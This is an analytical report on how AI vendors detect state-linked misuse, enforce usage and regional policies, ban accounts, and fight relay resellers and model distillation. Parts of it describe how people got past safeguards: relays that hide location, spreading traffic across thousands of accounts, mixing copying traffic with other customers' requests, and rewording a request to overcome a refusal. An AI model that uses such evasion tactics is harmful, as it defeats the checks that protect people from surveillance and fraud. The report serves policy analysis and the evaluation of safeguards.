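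Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports that the October 2026 cases were the first that OpenAI considered high-impact. The Russian operators used a "Social Research Center" in Latin America as a front, led by an invented woman named Mia Clark. OpenAI called it "the most complex attempt to run a front identity" it had disrupted. In May 2026 the operators released a fake recording of a Bolivian water official, who appeared to say that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny this. The operators also said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru to get schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whom many Poles revile. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) notes that a Peruvian outlet confirmed one such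 event. After a Polish report on the event, a far-right member of the European Parliament proposed an entry ban on Bandera's admirers.

Much of this came from reports that the operators had ChatGPT write for their superiors. Such reports are unreliable. OpenAI found that they credited the operators with events the operators had not caused, so it looked for independent traces such as fact-checks and official denials. These show that people noticed a fake, but not that anyone changed their mind. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats it as an open question whether such campaigns move public opinion at all.

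Closing the accounts probably did not stop the Russian operation, since AI-generated fakes were a minority of its work. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that local employees wrote much of the centre's output themselves, apparently without knowing whom they worked for. Publicity may have hurt the operation more than the ban did, because those employees can now find out. The case also shows that a vendor can expose an operation that barely depends on its model, here because an office worker regularly had ChatGPT write up the week's work.

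The Iranian operators depended on AI more than the Russians did. They used ChatGPT to pitch and polish long articles about the war between the United States and Iran under at least seven invented names. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled to write so convincingly a few years ago. Losing the account therefore probably hurt the Iranians more than the Russians, but it did not remove the articles they had already published. Middle East Monitor, a British outlet that had run at least 21 of them, took down the author pages. One persona's posts were still on the American site Daily Kos when NPR published its story.

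### Self-selected cases and self-graded evidence

Vendors choose striking cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found and do not represent typical misuse. It gives no total for state-linked operations, found or missed, so its list is as poor a guide to the catch rate as the list of smuggling prosecutions. A country missing from the list may still have agencies using the service, and four Chinese surveillance cases do not show that China is the main offender.

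Readers could use outside tips to estimate how many operations vendors miss, if vendors published the figures. If journalists and rival companies independently identified ten operations that used Claude, and Anthropic had already closed six of them, its detection rate for that sort of operation would be roughly 60 percent. The report includes only the tips that led to something new, so readers can't calculate this rate. The Central African case does prove that vendors miss some operations, because the account was supporting a daily radio operation when the tip arrived.

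Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes, apart from one case of distillation. This could mean that stronger safeguards work. But Claude Fable 5 came out only in June 2026 and the report stops in August, which left little time for people to misuse the model and for Anthropic to detect it.

Outsiders have even less evidence for judging who was behind an operation. Anthropic's November 2025 report attributes the espionage to the Chinese state without giving any evidence. The company may have good reason to withhold it, since publishing the clues would teach other groups to avoid them, but readers have to trust its judgement. Vendors also seem to apply different standards of attribution. Anthropic traced the Central African operation to Politology, a successor to part of Wagner that it says came under Russian foreign intelligence in late 2023. OpenAI found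 that the operators in its Latin American case asked about Politology far more than about any other Russian organisation, but named no agency.

Attribution may also be getting harder. Anthropic says that an attacker's skill is no longer a good clue to who they are, because individuals with AI now run campaigns that used to need a state's resources. Two members of a Chinese espionage team that targeted about 50 organisations were undergraduates. The clearest attributions in the reports come from people who told the model their job titles, which suggests that published cases over-represent careless users. Agency staff who never mentioned their employer could do the same work, and the vendor might mistake them for a market-research firm.

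The companies also have a stake in the subject. OpenAI devoted a full report to two Chinese campaigns that had almost no audience. One attacked the building of American data centres, and OpenAI connected the other to false claims about its own security. The facts may be entirely accurate, but they were given prominence partly because of whom the campaigns targeted. Outside evidence helps with facts that leave a public trace, but nobody outside the company can check the prompts. NBC News counted the Middle East Monitor articles itself, and Radio Free Europe looked into one of the invented journalists (Langmoen, *How Iranian Operatives Used AI To Publish Fake Stories In US Media*).

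Vendors seldom report what happened after a ban, so the last column of the table has many gaps. In the cases OpenAI tracked, the users came back. It closed the first STORM-2035 accounts in August 2024 and saw no sign of a meaningful audience (OpenAI, *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation*, 2024). By the following February, it had closed five more accounts tied to STORM-2035 or to another Iranian operation it had already disrupted (OpenAI, *Iranian influence nexus*, 2025). In June 2025, it reported that the group had returned again (OpenAI, *STORM-2035*, 2025). A Russian-linked operation that OpenAI had exposed in 2024 was also active the next year, promoting a brand called Newstop Africa (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic also expects the return of a man in Bangladesh who used 29 accounts to produce fake news for the Awami League, the party that lost power there in 2024.

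These returns are also evidence that the vendor could recognise the group again, which makes each new account less useful. But the vendor can't see what users do on another supplier's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) describes an influence operator linked to Chinese law enforcement who was already using more than one company's models.

The most trustworthy statements are those that embarrass the vendor. Anthropic had nothing to gain by disclosing that the Malian platform survived, that rewording a request overcame a refusal, or that a customer's stolen key worked for three weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic both admit that people in China, Russia and Iran used services closed to those countries, usually by disguising their location. The regional restriction failed in each of these cases, and the users were stopped because someone noticed what they were doing. Anthropic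 linked nine accounts to the Russian drone programmers, but eight of them had done only ordinary freelance work and apparently came to its attention because of the ninth.

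## Usage policies and counts of banned accounts

Threat reports cover the cases that a vendor finds most notable, but vendors close far more accounts than these reports describe. Anthropic alone banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Few of those can have belonged to intelligence services, and readers can't interpret the total without knowing what the rules forbid and whom they exclude.

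### What the policies forbid

The security agency that sorts dissidents' posts would violate several parts of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*. The policy forbids tracking people's online activities without their consent, compiling dossiers to harass or surveil them, and identifying content for a government to censor. It also forbids building or improving tools for such surveillance, which matters because the Malian consultant and the Iranian units used Claude largely to write software.

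The current version of Anthropic's usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications, with examples that draw on the influence operations, weapons work and surveillance the company had found in the past year. Rules against fake accounts and fabricated news sites, previously spread across several sections, are now in one section that covers both commercial and political campaigns. Clearer wording makes a ban easier to justify, but the old policy already prohibited this conduct, and Anthropic's difficulty was finding it.

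The policy still allows content moderation and anonymised analysis unless they serve a forbidden purpose. The vendor can seldom tell from a single prompt whether they do.

OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies allow national security and intelligence work only with the company's review and approval. Google's policy on generative AI forbids tracking or monitoring people without their consent, but lets the company make exceptions where the public benefit outweighs the harm. Anthropic may sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that tailor the restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers, if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. Its policy does not list which governments qualify. An agency with such a contract could therefore be working under terms that outsiders cannot read, much as Israel reportedly did with Google and Amazon.

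### Whom the vendors exclude

OpenAI and Google publish lists of the countries where they offer their models, and neither list includes mainland China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The lists are based on the user's location, not on who owns the company, so a Chinese company's office in Singapore is in a permitted country.

Anthropic closed that gap in its written policy in September 2025. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organisations controlled through ownership from a country where Anthropic's products are not permitted, wherever those organisations operate. This includes any entity "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly" by companies headquartered in such a country. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel these companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they might use Claude to develop competing models.

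The ownership threshold can be hard to apply. Suppose a Shanghai company owns 60 percent of a Singaporean holding company, which owns 60 percent of a Malaysian software firm. Multiplying the stakes gives the Shanghai company 36 percent of the Malaysian firm, which is below the threshold. But the Shanghai company controls the firm through the holding company, so the broader wording about control would exclude the firm. A joint venture that is exactly half Chinese-owned would also fall below the threshold, but the wording about control might still exclude it. In either case, Anthropic would first have to learn who the shareholders are.

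According to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*, the rule also covers organisations that reach Claude through cloud services. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* bind business customers and their users to the usage policy and the regional policy. A company that builds a product on Claude is therefore partly responsible for keeping excluded users out.

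An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to RTÉ's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*. Anthropic's revenue was $1.38 billion in that quarter, and at that pace a loss of $200 million a year would have been just under 4 percent of revenue. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer with 15 years' experience at international firms in China, expected a modest effect because many Chinese groups had already chosen local models. The executive's figure was a forecast made as the rule came in, so it does not show how many companies left, and some found ways round the rule.

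According to the Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, Anthropic still described itself in July 2026 as the only frontier AI company to restrict sales to Chinese-controlled companies, including their foreign subsidiaries. If that is right, a Chinese company's Singaporean subsidiary that Anthropic turns away can apply to Anthropic's main American competitors without lying about its owners.

### Bans and appeals

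Anthropic publishes the fullest count of closed accounts in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) and earlier editions of that page. The blog post *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* repeats the appeal figures for the second half of 2025.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
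| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 3% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and Anthropic does not explain why on its page. One possible reason is the company's growth, as its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was more than eight times that of the third quarter of 2025. Anthropic may also have improved its detection or faced more automated sign-ups. The grounds for a ban may have changed too. *System Trust and Reporting* mentioned only breaches of the usage policy in its August 2025 edition (Anthropic, 2025), but the January 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) added the terms of service and the regional policy. The newer count may cover more types of ban, or the newer edition may just describe the same count more fully.

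Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists both repeated misuse and signing up from an unsupported location as reasons for a ban, but the total of 11.4 million banned accounts is not broken down by reason. A banned student in Shanghai who wanted help with an essay would count the same as a banned officer there who wanted a dossier. Anthropic does not break the total down by country either, so readers cannot tell how many of the accounts were abroad.

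Anthropic also doesn't say how many people were behind the accounts. The man in Bangladesh who used 29 accounts would count 29 times if Anthropic banned them all. The research firm Sacra, drawing on Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, puts the number of smaller customers at about 40 million. If the banned accounts had mostly belonged to paying customers, Anthropic would have banned more than a quarter of that number in six months, so many were probably free or disposable.

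The count also depends on when the vendor acts. Microsoft reported in April 2025 that it was blocking about 1.6 million bot sign-up attempts an hour across its services. At that rate, blocked attempts would reach Anthropic's half-year total in about seven hours. A vendor that blocks bots at sign-up records no bans for them, while one that closes their accounts an hour later records millions. A higher count is therefore not evidence of stricter enforcement.

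A document for investors contains a more telling figure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports that customers Anthropic identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its $33.2 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. The figure mixes all kinds of breach and leaves out customers Anthropic failed to identify, but it shows that some rule-breakers were large customers and that Anthropic took their money before acting, if it has acted. Anthropic warned investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth, so it has a financial reason to be lenient with them.

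### Reports to authorities and government requests

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft publish no comparable figures on banned accounts. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives totals for government requests and child-safety reports but not for bans. Google's *EU DSA Report* for the first half of 2025 counts government orders for Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube but does not list its Gemini models. Google and Microsoft also publish the number of government requests for user data, but for all their services combined.

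The best figures are for child sexual abuse material, which American law requires companies to report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026 and Anthropic made 15,079. Anthropic says 12,614 of its reports came from matching uploads against databases of known images and 2,018 from a classifier for new images. No law requires vendors to report surveillance of dissidents in the same way, and there is no database of known prompts for sorting dissidents to match against.

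Vendors also publish counts of government requests for user data. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 309 requests and disclosed data in 209 cases, while Anthropic received 22 and disclosed data in nine. OpenAI's total rose to 794 requests in the next half-year. These figures exclude information that vendors volunteer, such as a warning from Anthropic to a government about a spying operation. Vendors can report some American national security demands only in wide ranges, so Anthropic could say only that it received between 0 and 99 in 2024.

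The European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires more detail. But OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company may record several actions for one piece of content and counts warnings as suspensions, so its figures do not show how many people were banned. They also cover only users in the EU. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of its Claude.ai service.

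### Why most flags would be wrong

Rare offenders are hard to find even with a very good detector. Suppose a vendor has 100 million accounts and hostile states run 1,000 of them. Its detector catches 90 percent of the hostile accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others. It would flag 900 hostile accounts and about 100,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts would be hostile.

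False flags are a bigger problem for a larger service. ChatGPT has about 900 million weekly users, according to Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European online-safety programme. With the same detector and the same 1,000 hostile accounts, OpenAI would face about 900,000 false flags, and roughly one flag in a thousand would be correct.

The same detector would work well against spam. If bots ran 10 million of the 100 million accounts, it would catch 9 million of them and wrongly flag 90,000 of the rest, so 99 percent of its flags would be right. Success against spam is therefore not evidence of success against spies. This difference may explain how a vendor can ban millions of accounts automatically and still rely on a handful of investigators to find an intelligence service.

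Suppose the vendor applies another test to the flagged accounts, such as whether they work from lists of named people. If the test picks out 80 percent of the hostile accounts and 1 percent of the innocent ones, it leaves 720 hostile accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones, so 42 percent of the remaining accounts are hostile. At two hours each, investigators could read all 1,720 in about 3,400 hours, or two people's work for a year. Reading every account the detector flagged would have taken more than a hundred people a year.

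This works only if the tests rely on different signals. If both react to Arabic text and a disguised location, they will often flag the same innocent accounts. If the second test also flagged 30 percent of the innocent accounts instead of 1 percent, about 30,000 would remain, and only about 2 percent of flags would be correct. The second test also misses 180 of the 900 hostile accounts the detector had found.

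OpenAI and Anthropic both describe systems of this general kind. Anthropic runs several classifiers at once, each looking for a particular harm.

### Identity checks

Vendors can also ask users to verify their identity. Since April 2025 OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves with government-issued ID before using some of its most capable models through the API. In July 2026 the Free Press Journal relayed a report that Anthropic asks for government ID from accounts it finds suspicious. Anthropic also runs programmes in which security researchers and life scientists can apply for looser safeguards. Asking a few thousand applicants for documents is much less intrusive than asking everyone, and it reduces the number of innocent people whom a classifier flags for doing their jobs.

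An identity check makes it harder to open accounts in bulk. It is much less effective against a state, which can issue genuine documents to its own staff or have a contractor sign up. It is also often poorly suited to enforcing regional rules, because a passport shows nationality, while Anthropic's rule depends on location and ownership. For example, a Chinese citizen living in Paris is a permitted user.

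The burden of enforcement falls mainly on ordinary users. In February 2026 Dataconomy reported researchers' findings that Persona, an identity-verification firm, had left its source code exposed on a server, including details of how it processes biometric data. The leak was of code rather than passports, but it shows why users may hesitate to hand over their documents. Dissidents in repressive countries have more reason than most to hesitate and to disguise their location. Human rights groups that collect threats against activists also work from lists of names. Some of the users most likely to look like the security agency are therefore the people it is hunting. In the example, investigators would read the private conversations of about 1,000 innocent people.

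### Wrongful bans

The 42,000 bans that Anthropic overturned in early 2026 are the closest thing to a count of its mistakes. *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, argues from the low success rate of appeals that Anthropic would rather ban ten thousand people wrongly than let one offender through. It assumes that most people who appeal are heavy users who rely on Claude for work. Some surely are, but unauthorised resellers also have good reason to appeal, and a developer in China can depend on Claude for a living and still be breaking the regional policy.

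The number of wrongful bans would be 42,000 if every wrongly banned user appealed and won, and about 1.2 million if all the banned accounts were as likely to be innocent as those whose owners appealed. The true number is probably well below 1.2 million, since nobody appeals the ban of a discarded bot account, but probably above 42,000, since some innocent users give up or lose their appeals. The rise in successful appeals from 3 to 11 percent suggests that Anthropic made more mistakes or reviewed appeals more generously, and the published counts are consistent with either explanation.

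Anecdotes are not much help. The blog post on team bans describes whole organisations losing access at once, which would be serious for a company that relies on Claude. But according to BleepingComputer, a security news site, a ban notice widely shared on social media, which told a user that Anthropic had reported them to the authorities, was fake.

Users appeal to the company that banned them. An independent reviewer would need to see the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe settles disputes between users and social media platforms, and its *Transparency Report* (2026) states that in the vast majority of suspension cases platforms are unable or unwilling to supply the content at issue. For an AI vendor, that content would be private conversations, so the reviewer would need the user's consent to read them.

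### What a useful enforcement record would contain

Many of the missing figures cover things that vendors already record or could estimate. The table lists the missing figures that would help most in judging enforcement abroad.

| What the vendor would publish | What readers could work out |
|---|---|
| Bans by ground, with misuse, location, ownership and spam kept apart | How many bans have anything to do with harm |
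| Estimated country of the user, with the share unknown | Whether enforcement reaches beyond the home market |
| Accounts grouped by suspected operator | How many people the vendor removed, and how many came back |
| Time from first breach to closure | How much harm came before the ban |
| Outside tips, and how many concerned users it had already banned | A rough detection rate |
| Results of re-checking a random sample of bans | The rate of wrongful bans |

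Parts of this exist elsewhere. Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026) shows that the EU's standard reporting template has separate sheets for "appeals and recidivism" and for automated tools, and the law requires companies to report the tools' error rates. ChatGPT will soon face stricter duties. Law Society Gazette's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026) reported at the end of August that the European Commission had designated it a very large online search engine, which gave OpenAI four months to comply. The new duties include assessing risks to public security and elections, but only as they affect the EU.

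Vendors could object that a breakdown of banned accounts by country would let a hostile agency work out whether it had escaped notice. To reduce that risk, they could publish the counts after a delay and as ranges, as they do with national security demands.

Estimating the share of wrongful bans would take little work. If reviewers re-checked 1,000 bans chosen at random and found 100 mistakes, the wrongful rate would be about 10 percent, give or take two points. Random sampling is impractical for finding spies the vendor missed, because with 1,000 hostile accounts in 100 million, reviewers would have to read the conversations of 100,000 users to find one, on average. An outside auditor could instead open 100 test accounts that behave like the security agency and count how many the vendor closes within a month. Thirty closures would suggest a detection rate of around 30 percent for that behaviour,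 although a real agency may be more careful than the auditor's imitation.

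## Resellers, relay services and model copying

Many of the accounts that vendors ban are shared by customers of relay services, which acquire accounts by the thousand to serve people whom the vendor refuses. A relay passes a customer's request to the model through an account in a permitted country and sends back the answer, so the vendor sees only the account. Most of the relays that researchers have studied serve users in China, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not offer their models. Storm-2139 sold access in a similar way, using stolen credentials.

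### The market for blocked models

The grey market drew wide attention in July 2026 through general-audience articles such as *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*. That article summarises *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026), which the newsletter ChinaTalk published in May. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, relied on informal conversations and desk research and did not count services or customers, so the ChinaTalk article is better evidence of how the trade works than of its size.

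Qian describes a chain of small businesses. Some acquire accounts in bulk, along with the identities and payment methods needed to sign up. Relay operators pool these accounts, take payment in yuan and replace accounts as the vendor closes them. Their customers include programmers, students, professors, companies and smaller resellers. Most businesses do only one or two of these jobs, so when a vendor shuts out one operator, the supply of accounts and the demand remain, and a replacement can start within hours.

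Relays typically charged one yuan, about 14 US cents, for usage that Anthropic bills at a dollar. Part of the discount comes from free trial credits and from flat-rate subscriptions that operators split among many users. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, also attributes part of it to stolen credit cards and to payments that resellers reverse after using the service.

Scarcity should push up prices. Banned Nvidia chips cost more in China than in the United States, but relays sold Claude at a steep discount, so Anthropic's regional restriction had evidently not made access to Claude scarce in China. The discount overstates how cheaply the relays supplied Claude, though, because some of what they sold under that name was not Claude.

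Evidence of the market's size is patchy, and neither of the two observations below shows how many users it has. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of an office building in Beijing's university district who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* reports that people in China were soon posting their impressions of Claude Fable 5 after Anthropic released it in June.

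Academic papers provide a firmer count, because researchers often publish their code. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 2,113 papers with public code from two 2024 conferences. They found 92 projects that called a model through an API, of which 21 (23 percent) used a relay. They then searched a code-sharing site for those relays, and for any others the search turned up, until they found no new ones. They identified 17 relays in 187 papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed journals and conferences. Most of the authors worked in places where vendors restrict access, such as China. The 23 percent figure applies to academics who publish their code and may be quite different among companies.

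### What buyers risk

A relay's customers can't easily check which model answered them. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on each of three popular relays and compared the answers with those from the official services. In 11 of the 24 combinations, the answers failed a fingerprint test, which identifies a model by its characteristic responses to chosen questions. Another three differed substantially from the official model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 percent of a set of medical questions correctly through Google and about 37 percent through the relays.

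Zhang and colleagues treat a fingerprint as supporting evidence because it cannot prove which model is running. They also decline to extend the result to the 14 relays they did not test. Qian overstates the finding by writing that they audited all 17. Even so, when a relay secretly substitutes a weaker model, its customer does not get the blocked one, so some relay traffic does not breach any American vendor's restriction.

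Customers have little recourse when this happens. Individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 relays, and four relays had closed by the time the paper appeared. Researchers who use relays may also publish results about "GPT-5" that came from some other model. Harmfulness scores measured through the relays ranged from below the official figure to nearly twice as high, so a paper that relied on them could overstate or understate a model's safety.

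The relay operator can also keep every prompt and answer, which for programmers include source code and sometimes passwords. Chinese developers told Qian that the operators' real business was selling these records and that cheap access merely attracted customers, but Qian could not verify that operators were systematically selling them. A September 2026 Anthropic report gave the developers' claim some support. According to the report, the Chinese developer SenseTime had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors and used them to train a model. Anthropic also alleged that another developer, MiniMax, ran its own relay through a shell company that concealed the connection. The relay offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and none of MiniMax's own, so Anthropic concluded that its purpose was to collect training data.

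### Access through subsidiaries and staff

Some large Chinese companies reached Claude without a relay service, through cloud providers and overseas subsidiaries, the Financial Times reported on 2 July 2026, citing people familiar with the matter. Ant Financial, the payments group, had given employees corporate Claude accounts through an internal network connected to its Singapore-based entity, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*, a summary of the newspaper's report.

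Five ByteDance employees told the Financial Times that the company did not itself help staff obtain Claude but had begun reimbursing engineers for personal subscriptions this year, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI丨Anthropic據報加大力道封堵 防中企繞道用Claude* (2026). Anthropic replied that it explicitly forbids anyone to use Claude, or help others use it, in unsupported regions such as China. The Financial Times also reported that Anthropic was stepping up its efforts to close the loopholes.

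Anthropic's ownership rule excludes Ant's Singaporean entity wherever it operates, so the failure was in applying the rule. If the accounts were in that entity's own name, a basic ownership check should have found them, because Ant is one of China's best-known companies. An ownership check would not have caught ByteDance's engineers, because each would have looked like a private customer with a personal subscription. Only the expense claims, which Anthropic cannot see, connected their accounts to ByteDance.

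Some international banks followed the rules without first being caught breaking them. JPMorgan removed Claude from the list of models available to its Hong Kong staff in June because of the wording of its licence, according to techpartner.news' *JPMorgan blocks Anthropic AI access for Hong Kong staff, FT reports* (2026). Goldman Sachs had done the same in April. A bank has lawyers who read contracts and a reputation to protect, so terms alone can change its behaviour. They are unlikely to deter the security agency that wants to sort dissidents' posts.

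Anthropic also tried to detect excluded users through its own software. Users found hidden code in Claude Code, its programming tool, that could flag people in China or with links to a Chinese AI lab. An Anthropic employee described it as an experiment from March to prevent account abuse, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem*. Alibaba then barred its staff from using Anthropic's tools from 10 July and put Claude Code on a list of high-risk software, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Bans Staff From Using Anthropic AI Tools Over Security Concerns* (2026). The discovery may have driven away more Chinese users than the code identified, and it gave legitimate customers elsewhere a reason to distrust the product.

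### Copying by distillation

Developers routinely make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of covertly distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges. It attributed more than 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

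The totals in Anthropic's September report are much larger. Alibaba had over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, and Moonshot had over 23 million in the same months. DeepSeek had over 12.1 million in 14 days of July, Zhipu 3.4 million in 17 days and Xiaomi about 400,000 in 20 days. Alibaba accounted for four-fifths of the combined total of roughly 190 million. Anthropic also named SenseTime and MiniMax but gave no totals for them.

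The increase from 16 million to 190 million does not measure how fast copying grew, because the periods differ and Anthropic may have become better at finding it. But it suggests that the bans and publicity in February had little lasting effect on the companies involved. DeepSeek had more than five times as many exchanges on an average day in July as Anthropic had attributed to its whole campaign in February.

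Spread over enough accounts, even these volumes look ordinary. The table divides exchanges by accounts wherever Anthropic gave both figures.

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, reported in February | about 24,000 | over 16 million | about 670 in total |
| Moonshot, over ten days | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | about 56, or fewer than 6 a day |
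| Alibaba, on its busiest days | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million a day | about 860 a day |
| Zhipu, over ten days | 273 | 770,609 | about 2,800, or 280 a day |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | about 270, or 13 a day |

A person asking Claude for help with homework could easily send more than six requests a day. A programming agent, which sends a new request for each step of its work, can send hundreds. If Anthropic had limited each account to 100 requests a day, the limit would not have affected Moonshot's average account, but it would have hampered many paying programmers. Alibaba would have needed 30,000 accounts instead of 3,500 to send as many requests as it did on its busiest days. That would have been expensive but probably possible, since in February Anthropic found a single relay network running more than 20,000 accounts at once.

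Averages can hide a few very busy accounts. If a tenth of the 24,000 accounts in February had carried 90 percent of the traffic, those 2,400 would each have sent about 6,000 requests, and a limit on requests per account might have caught them. The remaining accounts would have averaged about 74 requests each.

Anthropic therefore looks for connections between accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. Tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, all aimed at the same narrow ability, are also unlike normal use, even when each prompt is harmless. Relay networks weaken these signals by mixing the copying with requests from unrelated customers. This presumably takes them little extra effort, because they already have those customers.

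Anthropic says it attributed each of the February campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, request data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It says it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and watched MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release. Outsiders cannot see the request data, so readers have to trust Anthropic's attributions much as they do with state-linked accounts, although here the company is also accusing its competitors.

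### Customers who did not know they were using Claude

According to Anthropic, Moonshot used the 5,380 accounts to pass its own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as the work of its Kimi model, while saving at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of doing the same with some users of programming tools.

Some of those customers were users Anthropic's rules are meant to exclude. One, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded records from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether the person they tracked was behaving abnormally. Engineers working on a case-management system for a Chinese city's police thought they were using DeepSeek. An IT operator whose requests exposed live credentials for a Russian government database thought the same. None of them had tried to get around a regional restriction, and their supplier had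 sent their data to an American company.

These cases let Anthropic see surveillance work that would otherwise have stayed inside Chinese systems. Closing the accounts protects Claude from copying, but it probably does little to protect the person being filmed, since Moonshot can answer the next request with its own model, Kimi.

### The American advisory and the Chinese reply

The US government soon took up the accusations. According to written testimony by Mahmood (2026), OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies were distilling American models. TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reported that the White House issued a memo in April and that a State Department cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint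 advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies.

The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (listed under its international name, Z.AI). It describes distillation as the core of their strategy and calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because that figure leaves out the cost of the copied data. It also says the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) points out that this is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them.

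Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek copied a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. But the list includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. Both came out after the original V3 and R1, so they could have contributed only to later versions. The models that Moonshot allegedly copied include gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download. These errors are a reason not to rely on the advisory for which data went into which model, but they do not undermine the main accusation, which vendors had made independently.

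None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. The Chinese embassy dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development. The next day China's Ministry of Commerce said the allegations had no factual or legal basis and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). The ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and described the vendors' geographic restrictions as unfair contract terms.

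The ministry's defence of distillation is largely correct, but it does not cover the allegations about false identities, stolen payment cards and customers' data sent abroad without their knowledge. Its point about American companies also overlooks a difference in access. Chinese developers publish many of their models for others to download and build on, while Claude is available only under terms that the accused companies allegedly broke. Other critics find Anthropic's complaint hypocritical, since AI companies have trained on copyrighted work without permission. That may weaken Anthropic's moral case, but it does not affect whether its restrictions work.

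### How much copying helps

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said copying lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. The match may be only apparent, because a model can learn to do well on familiar tests without acquiring the ability behind them. Anthropic says its research found large gains in programming and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the copying campaigns collected, but its report gives no figures.

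The copied text is tiny compared with all the text used to train a model. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February come to 300 million tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 50,000 times as many. But copied answers are most useful in the last stage of training, when a model learns to reason and carry out tasks, and this stage needs far less data. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had used about 800,000 examples to pass on R1's reasoning to smaller models. Its February total was less than a fifth of that number and its July total was about 15 times that number, although not every exchange would have become training data.

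According to Lawfare, DeepSeek's own report on its V4 model puts it three to six months behind the best models. Copying could help explain why the gap is so small, and also why it persists, since a developer can copy an ability only after someone else releases a model that has it. Computing power is a limit too. Lawfare cites a Chinese blogger who attributes V4's inability to handle images to shortages of chips and cash. Lawfare argues that the United States needs both export controls and measures against distillation.

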